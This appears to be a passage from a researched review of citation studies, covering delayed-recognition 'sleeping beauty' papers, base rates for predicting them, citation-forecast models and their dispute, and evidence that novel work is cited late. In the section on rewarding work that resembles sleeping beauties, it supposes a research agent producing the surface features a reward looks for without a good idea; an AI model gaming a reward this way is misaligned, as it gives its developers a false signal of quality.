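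A d of 1 means that the first field cites the second as often as its size alone would suggest, and a low d means that such citations are rare. Miura and colleagues compared the awakening citations with 36,847 random ones from papers published in the same years. The two distributions of d overlapped almost completely, so a citation's rarity can't be used to tell whether it will awaken a paper. The researchers conclude that there is no easy way to detect an awakening early or to narrow down where it will happen.

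That conclusion is broader than the test, which covers only one signal. Other properties of a citing paper, such as its comments on the older work, might be better signals. And if the method often picks the wrong prince, its errors could hide a real difference. Still, an obvious sign would probably have shown up among so many pairs.

The study also found that 71 percent of princes came from the same field as the sleeping beauty, against 62 percent for random citations. Ke and colleagues report that about 80 percent of the 1,000 most delayed papers receive at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. These findings seem to conflict, but a paper could well have a prince in its own field and still get most of its citations from other fields. Ke and colleagues count all of a paper's citations, and only for the most extreme cases, while Miura and colleagues count one citation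 per paper in a much larger group. Miura and colleagues also define fields by citation links, which tends to put papers that cite each other in the same field. In 15 percent of their pairs, the two papers' fields were separate at the awakening but had merged by 2020, compared with 9 percent for random citations.

### Attempts at early identification

Among sleeping beauties, van Raan's 2017 study found almost no correlation between a paper's citation rate during its sleep and its rate after awakening (−0.10 for papers that patents cite and −0.06 for the others). Citations to the medical papers do rise slowly toward the end of the sleep, which could give a few years' warning, but only after most of the delay is over.

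Dey and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish sleeping beauties from other papers using 14 features, including the authors' records, the publication venue, the references and any citations so far. They used 2,300 papers of each kind, all published between 1960 and 1980. With the information available in 1980, the classifier caught 1,046 of the sleeping beauties (45 percent) and wrongly flagged 380 of the other papers (17 percent), so 73 percent of its flags were right. With the information available in 1995, it caught 65 percent of the sleeping beauties and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the other papers.

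Dey and colleagues describe the 1980 result as identifying papers immediately after publication, but a paper from 1965 was fifteen years old by then and might have awoken. The most informative feature was how widely a paper's existing citations were spread across subfields, which is no help for a paper without citations. *Identifying potentially excellent publications using a citation-based machine learning approach* (Hu, Cui and Lin, 2023) also relies on citation measures, so it has the same limitation.

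A more serious problem is that the study covers only papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011, so the classifier was apparently separating late successes from early ones. Somebody looking for future sleeping beauties has to separate them from the far larger number of papers that will never succeed. Sleeping beauties also made up half of the papers in the test, but under 3 percent of the data as a whole.

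### The base rate

Van Raan and Winnink give the best figure for how often a neglected paper recovers. They counted the medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged at most one citation a year in their first five years. Of these, 5,247 averaged at least five citations a year over the next five years, and 4,281,407 did not. That is about 1 in 800, which they round to 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that a test for future sleeping beauties catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 5 percent of other papers. Among a million little-cited papers, about 1,000 will awaken, and the test finds 800. It also flags 5 percent of the remaining 999,000, or about 50,000. Only 800 of nearly 51,000 flags are right, or 1.6 percent. In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of future cases that the test catches, and f the share of other papers that it wrongly flags:

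share of flags that are right = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to several tests. The rows for Dey and colleagues rest on the generous assumption that their classifier would do as well on ordinary neglected papers as it did on successful ones.

| Test | Correct flags per million papers | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
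| Dey and colleagues, 1980 information | 455 | about 165,000 | 0.3% |
| Dey and colleagues, 1995 information | 653 | about 168,000 | 0.4% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.08% | 800 | about 800 | 50% |

For half of its flags to be right, the first test would have to wrongly flag no more than one paper in about 1,250. Catching more of the true cases would hardly help, because even if it caught all 1,000, only 2 percent of its flags would be right.

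Patent citations have the same problem as a predictor. Patents cited 313 of the 5,247 medical sleeping beauties during the five-year sleep, so a test based on patents would miss 94 percent of them. If patents cited even 1 percent of the papers that never awoke during the same period, the test would wrongly flag nearly 43,000 papers, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged papers would be sleeping beauties.

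The base rate depends on the definition. Counting every paper that slept for five to 20 years roughly doubles the number of medical sleeping beauties, and the first test would then be right about 3 percent of the time. Stricter definitions lower the base rate. Van Raan's 2015 study found 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years. Only 52, about 1 in 19,000, averaged five or more citations a year over the next two years.

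### Rewarding work that resembles a sleeping beauty

An agent's new idea has no citation history, so a reward for resembling sleeping beauties could only use other features, such as distance from accepted knowledge or a lack of interest among reviewers. Plenty of forgotten papers share these features, and an agent could produce these features without having a good idea.

Even the 1.6 percent test is useful to a funder or a reader who can examine each flagged paper and discard the bad ones. The flagged papers are 16 times as likely to awaken as an average neglected paper, and the best of them might be very valuable. But if the test were used as a reward in training, nobody would discard the bad ones. The algorithm would make the behavior behind every flagged attempt more likely, and more than 98 percent of those attempts would resemble papers that stayed forgotten, so the agent would mostly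 learn to write more papers like those. The agent's true rate could be even lower than 1.6 percent, because van Raan and Winnink's papers had all appeared in scientific journals, while an agent's raw ideas have passed no such filter.

An agent also shouldn't get credit for neglect itself. About six in ten medical papers from 1980 to 2007 were little cited in their first five years, so neglect hardly distinguishes one paper from another. A neglected paper is more likely to be a sleeping beauty than a paper picked from the whole set, about 1 in 800 compared with 1 in 1,300, but only because sleeping beauties are neglected by definition. It is less likely ever to be widely cited. In physics, chemistry and engineering, van Raan found 76 papers that drew at least five citations a year from the start for every one that reached that rate after a ten-year sleep.

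All these figures measure recognition, not merit. Some of the 4.3 million medical papers that stayed asleep may be excellent work that nobody noticed, or that nobody had a use for. If so, some of the false alarms are good papers, but citation records can't show which ones.

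## How well do early signals predict long-term citations?

Citations are much easier to forecast for ordinary papers than for sleeping beauties. Most papers that will be well cited are first cited within a few years, and those early citations are a fair guide to the next few decades. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) is the best-known attempt to express this pattern as a formula. Its model also helps explain why forecasts are less accurate for the papers with the greatest impact.

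### A formula for a paper's citations

In the model, papers with many citations attract more because they are easier to come across, which is called preferential attachment. Papers also age, as later work absorbs their ideas and interest in them fades. Each paper has a fitness, a single number for how strongly researchers respond to it compared with other papers. Wang, Song and Barabási infer this number from the paper's citations, without trying to judge its novelty or importance.

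Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, write the same idea as an equation. A paper with c citations at time t gains new ones at the rate

dc/dt = λ × f(t) × (m + c)

where λ is the paper's fitness and f(t) its ageing curve. The constant m gives every paper some visibility from the start, since otherwise a paper without citations could never get its first. Wang, Song and Barabási set m to 30 and interpret it as the average number of references in a paper. The ageing curve is lognormal, so it rises to a peak and then declines slowly:

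f(t) = 1 / (√(2π) × σ × t) × exp[−(ln t − μ)² / (2σ²)]

A larger μ means that the citations come later, and a larger σ that they spread over a longer time.

To get the total number of citations, one divides both sides of the rate equation by (m + c) and adds up from publication to time t. The left side becomes ln[(m + c)/m]. The right side becomes λ × Φ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution at (ln t − μ)/σ. It is the part of the ageing curve that has already passed, and it rises from 0 to 1. Solving for c gives

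c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ) − 1)

After a very long time Φ reaches 1, and the paper's ultimate impact is

c(∞) = m × (e^λ − 1)

In the model, a paper's final citation total depends only on its fitness, λ, and not on timing. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 51.5 citations. One *Physical Review* paper that Wang, Song and Barabási use as an example has a λ of 2.87, which gives about 500.

Because λ is in the exponent, a small error in λ causes a larger error in the forecast. If the estimate of λ for the example paper is 10 percent too high, the forecast rises from about 500 to 675 citations, or 35 percent too many. An estimate 10 percent too low gives 367, or 26 percent too few. The same relative error in fitness causes a larger forecast error for highly cited papers than for less cited ones. For a paper with λ = 1, an estimate 10 percent too high raises the forecast by only 17 percent.

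Timing still matters a great deal for early forecasts. The table applies the formula to three papers. The first two have the timing of the *Physical Review* example (μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2, which make sense only with time in days). The third is an invented paper with the same high fitness but a higher μ, so its citations come about nine times later.

| Years after publication | λ = 1 | λ = 2.87 | λ = 2.87, nine times slower |
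|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 113 | 4 |
| 10 | 34 | 231 | 13 |
| 30 | 47 | 422 | 66 |
| Eventually | 52 | 499 | 499 |

After ten years the slow paper has fewer than half as many citations as the paper with λ = 1, although it will eventually have almost ten times as many as that paper. Its thirteen citations at that point are about as consistent with a weak paper as with a strong, slow one, so the estimate of λ could be badly wrong.

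It is also uncertain whether early citations cause later ones. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, points out that past and future citations would correlate even without preferential attachment. If each paper had its own constant citation rate, papers with a high rate would have more citations so far and would also get more next year. Wang, Song and Barabási do have some evidence for preferential attachment. When they remove it from their model, the model still works for papers with few citations but fails for those with a medium or high number. If they are right, some of a paper's long-term impact comes from early luck, so a reward based on impact would partly reward luck.

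### The test and its sample

Wang, Song and Barabási tested the model on 4,492 papers from the 1960s in the *Physical Review* journals. They fitted λ, μ and σ to the first years of each paper's citations and calculated a range for its total at year 30. With five years of history, 93.5 percent of the papers were within their range 25 years on. (That is the training period in the article's text. The caption to the chart of these results gives ten years.)

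The range extends two standard deviations from the most likely forecast. If forecasting errors follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of papers will fall inside such a range, however wide it is. The result shows that the model's uncertainty estimates are realistic, but the uncertainty could still be large. Older growth curves, also used to model the spread of new products, failed this test, underestimating citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

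Wang, Song and Barabási's sample leaves out most sleeping beauties because it includes only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years. A paper in what van Raan calls a deep sleep would have about five at most by then, so it would be excluded, as would the EPR paper. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) applied the same rule to the same journals for 1960 to 1968, and only 20.75 percent of the papers passed.

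Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model misses delayed impact. It can describe a slow, smooth rise in citations but can't predict a revival caused by outside events. Their examples are older papers on superconductivity, which gained citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, and Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random graphs, which became highly cited four decades later when network science emerged.

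For most papers in the *Physical Review* data, early and long-term citations correlate, but the correlation breaks down for the papers with the most long-term citations. Papers with 400 or more citations after 30 years had fewer citations at two years than the general trend would suggest. Wang, Song and Barabási think that the further a discovery departs from accepted ideas, the longer the community takes to appreciate it.

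Wang, Song and Barabási propose ultimate impact as a better measure than early citations or journal reputation, which already influence grants, awards and salaries. They support this by comparing papers from 1990 in *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, three journals with very different citation rates. Papers with fitness λ near 1 had different citation counts after two years but similar ones after twenty, while papers with equal counts after two years diverged later. But the three researchers seem to have estimated λ from the full twenty years. If so, the convergence is to be expected and doesn't show that anyone could have known λ at year two.

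### The dispute in *Science*

In July 2014, *Science* published a critique of the model and a reply. In *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis. (This is Jian Wang, while the first author of the model is Dashun Wang.) For 14.75 percent of the papers, the fitted μ was above 5 and the fitted λ above 10. A λ of 10 implies an ultimate impact of about 660,000 citations, and if time is in years, a μ of 5 means that a paper's citations take almost 150 years to pick up. They also found that the model predicted a paper's long-term citation count less accurately than using its short-term count as the forecast.

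In *Response to Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators and Hua-Wei Shen blamed overfitting. They argued that three adjustable numbers can follow the noise in a short citation history, and that adding a prior, a standard remedy, prevents this. A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible, and it pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. They also reported that the model beats the simple forecast with or without a prior.

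In their longer paper, Shen and colleagues estimate the prior from all the papers together and find an average λ of 0.78 with a standard deviation of about 0.34. A λ of 10 would be 27 standard deviations above the average, so a few noisy years can't produce an estimate that high. With the prior and ten years of history, the average error over the next ten years was about 8 percent for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. Without the prior, the forecasts were good for most papers and very bad for a handful. The critics used the mean percentage error, according to the survey *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (2020), and a handful of enormous errors can dominate a mean, which helps to reconcile the two sides.

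However, an error of 8 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the forecast is for a paper's total citations, including those it already has. If a paper has 100 citations after ten years and gains ten more in the next ten, a forecast of no new citations is off by only 9 percent. Traag recommends testing forecasts on the new citations alone. He also observes that the critics' simple forecast can score well but is uninformative, since it amounts to predicting no change.

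A prior pulls estimates toward the average, which is right for nearly every paper but would probably also lead the model to underrate a great one until the evidence is strong.

Reia and Fontanari later ran an independent test over 50 years. They sorted the 4,669 papers that had passed the ten-citation rule into four groups by the shape of their citation histories, regardless of how many citations they had. They then fitted several models to the first ten years of citations and compared the forecasts with the citation totals at year 50.

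| Group | Papers | Share of 50-year citations received in first two years | Most accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1,686 | more than 50% | no further citations |
| Fast | 1,654 | about 24% | Wang, Song and Barabási's model |
| Slow | 955 | about 14% | Wang, Song and Barabási's model |
| Slowest | 374 | about 7% | Wang, Song and Barabási's model |

Both sides of the 2014 dispute were partly right. For over a third of the papers, no forecast is more accurate than assuming that citations have stopped, but the model is clearly better for the rest. The critics showed that fitting the model to each paper separately can go badly wrong and that the simple forecast is hard to beat on many papers. The reply showed that the worst errors are avoidable, but the model still cannot predict a revival in citations.

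The slowest group makes up 8 percent of the sample, but a paper in it has a 60 percent chance of being among the most-cited tenth after 50 years, which implies that the group supplies nearly half of that tenth. After two years, its papers have about as many citations as the others, and the model's average error for them at year 50 is about 40 percent. A typical paper in this group starts gaining citations faster about 20 years after publication, long after the period covered by the data used for the forecast.

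Short-term citation counts have some value for evaluation, although Reia and Fontanari conclude that they are essentially worthless. The slowest group already has the highest median count after ten years. And if a paper that will reach 500 citations gets a forecast of 300, the forecast is off by 40 percent but still marks the paper as important. However, every paper in this study had ten citations within five years, so people noticed even the slowest group early.

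### How long to wait

Forecasts improve quickly over the first few years. For all 1980 papers in the Web of Science, the correlation between early citations and the total after 31 years is 0.27 at year one and 0.76 at year three, according to figures quoted in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2018).

Some of this correlation is automatic, because the total includes the early citations. Traag gives a formula for how much. If a paper's citations each year were completely random, the count after t years would still correlate with the count Δt years later at

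√(t / (t + Δt))

For total citations after 31 years, the figure is 0.18 at year one and 0.31 at year three. This comparison is rough because the published figures are rank correlations. The first year's citations therefore improve only a little on chance, while three years' citations improve on it a lot.

Early citation counts predict later ones better in some fields than in others. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) follows papers from 1999 to the end of 2008. In mathematics, the correlation with final counts is only 0.25 for the earliest counts and 0.59 for counts at the end of 2000. Early counts in mathematics are often zero or one, which gives little basis for prediction. Biochemistry and molecular biology had the strongest correlations of the seven fields compared. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* reports that economics papers that reach five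 citations take about four years on average to do so. It concludes that a three-year citation window is too short for the great majority of papers and that ten years seem to be enough.

The group of highly cited papers also takes time to settle. *Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) compares the highly cited papers in one citation window with those in the next, slightly longer one. The overlap reaches 80 percent after three or four years in physics and five or more in mathematics. Delayed papers need longer still. In *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?*, they overtake the flashes in the pan between years five and ten, but pass papers with a normal citation history only in the second decade.

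Waltman reviews several studies that support using short citation windows, since they find that scores for whole groups of papers hardly depend on the window. One of them, by Jonathan Adams, found that citations after one year correlate strongly with citations after ten for large samples of British papers in the life and physical sciences. Adams did not extend this claim to individual papers. Averaging over many papers cancels random errors, so a university's score can be reliable even if the scores of its papers are not, but averaging doesn't cancel a consistent error. If short windows always undervalue work that is slow to gain citations, a university that specializes in such work will score too low, however many papers it publishes. The same would hold for a research agent with thousands of scored attempts.

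A lack of early citations is a sign that a paper may stay uncited. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (Lerman, Hodas and Wu, 2017) examined more than 450,000 physics papers and found that a paper is most likely to get its first citation eight to ten months after publication. After that, the probability falls roughly as the paper's age to the power of −2.3, so a first citation is about 200 times less likely at ten years than at one.

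### The journal and the first citers

Information about the journal can improve predictions when a paper has had little time to collect citations. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a given year to its papers from the previous two years. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang (2013), in *How to improve the prediction based on citation impact percentiles*, ranked 475,391 papers from 1980 by citations within their fields. First-year citations explained 9 percent of the variation in rank after 31 years. Adding the impact factor raised this to 19 percent, and adding the numbers of authors, references and pages raised it to 25 percent. Two years of citations explained 35 percent alone and 43 percent with all the other factors included. After about three years, the extra information no longer helped.

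Stegehuis and colleagues forecast a paper's long-term citations from only two things, its journal's impact factor and the citations it receives by the end of the year after publication. They left out the numbers of references and pages because authors who knew that the forecast used them could write longer papers with more references. They also left out the authors' past success, since using it would make earlier success count twice. Their data were 56,207 physics papers from 1984, with citations up to 2013.

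Instead of one number per paper, they forecast a range of outcomes. The p-th quantile, q(p), is the number of citations that a share p of similar papers stay below. Their formula is

ln q(p) = C + β × ln(impact factor) + γ × ln(first-year citations + 0.5)

with separate values of C, β and γ for each p. Both signals improved the forecast, and using them together worked better than using either alone. But β and γ shrink as p rises, so the journal and the early citations matter less for a paper's chance of becoming highly cited than for its chance of doing moderately well.

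Their forecasts also went out of date. When they fitted the model to papers from 1990 and applied it to papers from 2000, only about 43 percent of the newer papers fell below the predicted median, instead of the expected half. Papers had begun to cite more references, which raised citation counts overall. Dividing each count by the average for that year fixed the problem. A reward model trained on old papers would need the same kind of correction, but some changes in citation habits are harder to measure.

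Traag argues that publication in a prominent journal itself brings a paper more readers and citations. If so, the impact factor predicts citations partly because it helps cause them, and two equally good papers can end up with different citation counts because a prominent journal accepted only one of them.

Long-term citations are also related to who cites a paper early, though in a less obvious way. *Understanding the Impact of Early Citers on Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Singh, Pal and colleagues, 2017) covered 949,336 computer science papers with at least one citation in their first two years. The study counted authors as influential if they had at least 21 papers or 250 citations, roughly the top 5 percent. Among papers whose early citers were mostly influential, those whose citers had published more received fewer citations in the long run. Among papers with less established early citers,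 those whose citers had published more received more citations, though this relationship weakened over time. In one pair of papers with 13 early citations each, the paper whose early citers had published 19 papers on average received 79 further citations, and the one whose early citers had published 37 on average received 34.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to attention stealing, in which others read and cite a well-known researcher's paper instead of the earlier paper it cites. The effect was strongest when the influential citer had coauthored with the original paper's authors. The explanation is plausible, but the data show only a correlation, and established researchers may cite more in crowded areas where every paper dates quickly. When Singh and colleagues added the early citers to other information about each paper, their best model's forecasts correlated with actual citation counts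 at 0.97 three years after publication and 0.76 after eleven. Those forecasts already used two years of citations, so the year-three figure is much less impressive than it looks.

In physics, Lerman and colleagues also found no special benefit from being cited by a popular paper. They compared papers whose citing papers had collected the same total number of citations. When that total was ten, papers cited by ten different papers received about seven new citations, while those cited by only one received fewer than two. Interest from many separate readers seems to be a better sign of future citations than a single citation from a popular paper.

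### Online attention and reviewers' scores

Online attention appears within days, much sooner than citations. Stegehuis and colleagues mention downloads and the number of people who save a paper in reference software as possible predictors, but tested neither. Lerman and colleagues cite studies in which papers covered in the popular press, or placed at the top of the daily list of new physics preprints, later received more citations. A paper's place on a list has little to do with its content, so these findings suggest that visibility alone can bring citations. They are weaker evidence that early attention identifies good work.

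Reviewers' scores are the only signal here that exists before anyone else has read the paper, so they are the closest to what a research agent would need. But they are noisy. Traag cites studies since 1981 in which reviewers agreed little with each other, and the two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees fit that pattern. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first of these experiments in 2014, later compared the scores with citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The reviewers were apparently better at recognizing poor papers than at picking out the best.

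Despite the lack of a correlation among accepted papers, the scores can still improve the average quality of the papers that are accepted. As Traag describes, once a committee has selected on a noisy score, the accepted papers differ less in quality than the submissions did, so noise accounts for more of the differences between their scores.

Lutz Bornmann and Hans-Dieter Daniel found that papers accepted by a leading chemistry journal, *Angewandte Chemie International Edition*, later received more citations than those it had rejected. Traag objects that the journal's prestige may have produced some of the difference. Reviewers may also mark down novel work, which would hurt the papers whose citations are already hardest to forecast.

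### Accuracy on average and at the extreme

A forecast can be accurate for nearly all papers and still fail for the most important ones. In the test by Wang, Song and Barabási, about 290 of 4,492 papers (6.5 percent) fell outside their predicted range. The top 1 percent of the sample is only 45 papers, so the model could have been wrong about all of them and still have reached 93.5 percent. It probably wasn't that bad, but the correlation between early and late citations breaks down among the most-cited papers, which suggests that errors are more common there.

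The usual measures of accuracy hide such failures, because a mean percentage error gives a paper with 1,000 citations the same weight as a paper with ten. Equal weighting is reasonable for a librarian or a university that wants a fair picture of its whole output, but less suitable for rewarding conceptual work if most of the value comes from a few exceptional ideas. A reward model trained to minimize average error will be good at ranking ordinary papers, since almost all its training examples are ordinary.

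More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Stegehuis and colleagues looked at groups of papers with the same impact factor, and at groups with the same number of first-year citations. In every group the highest counts followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few papers lie far above the rest. They estimate that this tail begins at about the 95th percentile. Above that point,

q(p) = q(0.95) × [0.05 / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

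where a smaller α means a more extreme tail. Early studies of citation counts that Traag reviews imply an α of 1.5 to 2. With α = 2, the paper at the 99.9th percentile of such a group has about seven times as many citations as the paper at the 95th. With α = 1.5, it has nearly fourteen times as many. Yet a reward based on the impact factor and first-year citations would give both papers the same score if they matched on those two signals.

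## Do citations register novel and conceptual work, early or late?

The exceptional papers that citation forecasts miss could be a random mixture or mostly papers with new ideas. Several studies have tested this by measuring how novel papers were when they appeared and then following their citations. Citations may also never fully register conceptual work, however long one waits, because an idea can change a field without drawing citations in proportion to its influence.

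### Combinatorial novelty

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017). Its first author, Jian Wang, also led the critique of the citation model in *Science*. The study treats research as combining existing knowledge, and each journal as a body of knowledge. A paper has combinatorial novelty if its reference list includes journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scores higher the more distant those journals are from each other.

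To score a paper from 2001, they list every pair of journals among its references and keep the pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They then measure how closely related the two journals in each new pair already were. Every journal has a profile, which records how often papers from 1998 to 2000 cited it alongside each other journal. The similarity of two profiles is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if no third journal appears in both profiles and 1 if the profiles are proportional. The paper's score is

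novelty = Σ [1 − cos(i, j)], over all new pairs of journals i and j

In their illustration, journals 1 and 2 form a new pair. Earlier papers cited journal 1 three times with journal 3 and five times with journal 5. They cited journal 2 six times with journal 3, twice with journal 4 and three times with journal 5. The cosine similarity between the two journals is (3 × 6 + 5 × 3) / (√34 × √49), or about 0.81, so the new pair adds 0.19 to the score, compared with 1 for two journals that were never cited with the same other journal.

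One of the real papers from 2001 showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks enzymes that suppress the activity of genes. It cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. Together they give the paper a novelty score of 6.89, which puts it in the top 1 percent of its field. It became one of the field's most-cited papers and led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

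About 89 percent of the 661,643 papers have no new pairs and score zero. Wang and colleagues call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1 percent for its field, and moderately novel if it has a new pair but scores lower. The median number of new pairs is seven for highly novel papers and one for moderately novel papers.

The measure can miss conceptual work, because a paper that proposes a new theory while citing its field's usual journals scores zero. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, found no agreed classification of novelty in the 37 publications they covered, though some of these separate new theories from new methods and results. Counting journal pairs can't make that distinction. To exclude trivial pairings, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. Nobody could apply that condition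 to an idea that appeared today, but their results held when they relaxed it.

### When novel papers get their citations

Wang and colleagues followed the papers for 15 years. They compared novel papers with papers from the same field that had no new pairs, adjusting for number of references, number of authors, and international collaboration.

| Compared with papers without new pairs | Highly novel (1% of papers) | Moderately novel (10% of papers) |
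|---|---|---|
| Less likely to be in the top 1% by citations | in windows shorter than 3 years | in windows shorter than 5 years |
| More likely to be in the top 1% | from year 4 | from year 9 |
| Odds of being in the top 1% after 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from their own field | no clear difference | about 10% lower |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher | 37% higher |
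| Dispersion of citation counts | 18% higher | no clear difference |
| Impact factor of the journal | 17% lower | 10% lower |

Highly novel papers gain a citation advantage in the fourth year, and it then keeps growing, so a three-year citation window misses it. Moderately novel papers, which are ten times as common, show no advantage even in a five-year window. These delays are short compared with the EPR paper's 59 years, but they describe whole groups, and some papers in a group that is ahead by year four can still go unnoticed for decades.

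The effect on a single paper is modest, and most highly novel papers never become famous. If an ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance of reaching the most-cited 1 percent, a comparable highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.6 percent. The novel paper's odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth, rather than the middle of the range, are also 15 percent higher.

The citation advantage of highly novel papers comes almost entirely from other fields. In their own field, these papers are less likely to be top-cited for the first seven years, and after that they only catch up. For papers of every kind, citations from other fields also arrive later, and in each of the first seven years there are fewer of them than citations from the paper's own field. A reward model trained only on citations from a paper's own field would miss the advantage of novel work, however many years of citations it counted.

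Journals may add to the problem. Impact factors depend on early citations, so an editor who wants a high one has a reason to reject papers that gain citations slowly. Researchers may also not submit their novel papers to leading journals. But the choice of journal can't fully explain the delay, because novel papers in high-impact journals also gain their citations late. The forecast by Stegehuis and colleagues uses only the journal's impact factor and first-year citations, and both would count against a novel paper.

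Wang and colleagues considered whether differences in quality could explain these results. Neither lower nor higher quality alone fits the whole pattern, though they had no direct measure of quality to settle the matter. Lower quality would explain why novel papers start slowly and appear in lesser journals, but not why they end up among the most cited more often. If novel papers were simply better, they should do well from the start.

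### Other kinds of novelty

Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, also find that unusual papers get their citations late. Instead of looking for new pairs of journals, they compare how often papers cite two journals together with how often this would happen by chance:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The expected count comes from randomly swapping citations between papers. A negative z means the pair is rarer than expected by chance, and a paper is highly atypical if the median z of its pairs is negative. Among papers from 1970, the beauty coefficient of conventional papers stops rising within a decade, while that of the more atypical papers keeps rising because larger bursts of citations are still arriving. However, the correlation between atypicality and the beauty coefficient is only 0.08, far too weak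 to identify future sleeping beauties.

Papers that combine existing topics may gain citations more easily than papers that introduce new ones. Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Novelty*, examined about 40,700 papers on philanthropy and nonprofit organizations. Papers that connected distant topics or strengthened rare connections received more citations within five years. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that highly novel papers were ahead by year four. But introducing a topic new to the field had no measurable effect on citations. The estimate for each new topic ranges from 14 percent fewer citations to 13 percent more. New topics seemed to bring citations when many later papers took them up, but that pattern was not statistically significant.

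The topics in this study seem to be broad subject categories, so a new topic may not be a conceptual contribution. The first paper on nonprofits to draw on ecology, for example, could introduce a new topic even without a new idea. The study also covers a single field with unsettled standards, so its results may not carry over to physics or computer science.

Inventors may be quicker than scientists to use novel work. Ke (2020), in *Technological impact of biomedical research*, measured the novelty of 3.7 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999 by the share of new pairs among the subject headings that librarians had given them. By 2012, patents had cited 14 percent of the highly novel papers and 8 percent of those without a new pair. Among the cited papers, the first patent citation came after an average of 9.4 years for the highly novel ones and 10.1 years for the others. Ke suggests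 that novel papers deal with less popular topics and so face less competition for inventors' attention.

This result shows that the delay is not universal, but it doesn't contradict the findings about scientists, who are a different audience. It also offers little help with early prediction, because a wait of more than nine years is longer than most citation windows, and patents had cited none of the other 86 percent of highly novel papers.

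### How experts score novel proposals

Instead of using citations, a developer could ask experts which new ideas look promising and train a reward model on their answers. But an experiment at an American medical school suggests that experts undervalue novelty too (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*).

The school invited short research proposals on a disease of the hormone system and received 150. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of its researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals, without the authors' names. The evaluators gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10 for likely impact. As in Ke's study, a proposal's novelty was the share of its subject-heading pairs that had never occurred together in the biomedical literature.

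Scores rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Boudreau and colleagues fitted a straight line that put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores. The line exaggerates the penalty for proposals of middling novelty, since the drop was concentrated among the most novel. They also fitted it to only 689 of the scores, because they had the necessary information about authors only for proposals from within the university.

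Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. This effect is causal because evaluators were randomly assigned, and those at different distances scored the same proposals. Random assignment can't establish a causal effect of novelty, because every evaluator of a proposal sees the same degree of novelty. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the proposal's subject and length and the author's record, among other things. They think evaluators misjudge ideas outside the established framework, but they can't rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising.

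The citation data are some evidence against that possibility. Over 15 years, the highly novel papers in Wang and colleagues' study averaged about 16 percent more citations than comparable papers without new pairs. But those papers had already passed peer review, and a field's top 1 percent is a much smaller group than the top fifth of a set of proposals.

If the penalty is a real bias that evaluators share, adding evaluators won't remove it, and a reward model trained on their average scores would learn to mark down the most novel ideas.

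### What the most-cited papers contain

Even if a developer could wait for a paper's entire citation history, the count would favor work on methods and software. Nature's *The top 100 papers* ranks the most-cited papers in the Web of Science as of 2014, and the vast majority describe experimental methods or software. The top paper, published in 1951, describes a method for measuring the protein in a solution and had more than 305,000 citations. Its lead author, Oliver Lowry, wrote that he knew it was "not a great paper". The papers that announced the double helix of DNA and high-temperature superconductivity had far fewer than the 12,119 citations needed to make the list. *Science's golden oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025) reports that papers on artificial intelligence, scientific software and methods for improving research also dominate the references in papers from 2023.

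An application can also draw more attention than the idea behind it. In 1979, Bradley Efron devised the bootstrap, which estimates the reliability of a result by resampling the data. Joe Felsenstein's later paper on using it for evolutionary trees ranks 41st on Nature's list. Felsenstein calls Efron's idea much more fundamental, but says his own paper had a much larger pool of researchers to cite it because it applied the idea to biology. Martin Bland and Douglas Altman's paper on comparing two measurement methods ranks 29th, although another statistician had introduced the same idea 14 years earlier in a less accessible form.

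Theoretical papers can still rank among the most cited if the theory becomes part of everyday research. Density functional theory simplifies the calculation of how each electron behaves by treating the others as a smeared-out average. Walter Kohn's founding papers from the 1960s rank 34th and 39th. Researchers needed a few decades to find ways of applying the theory to real materials, and two papers with technical recipes for doing so rank 7th and 8th.

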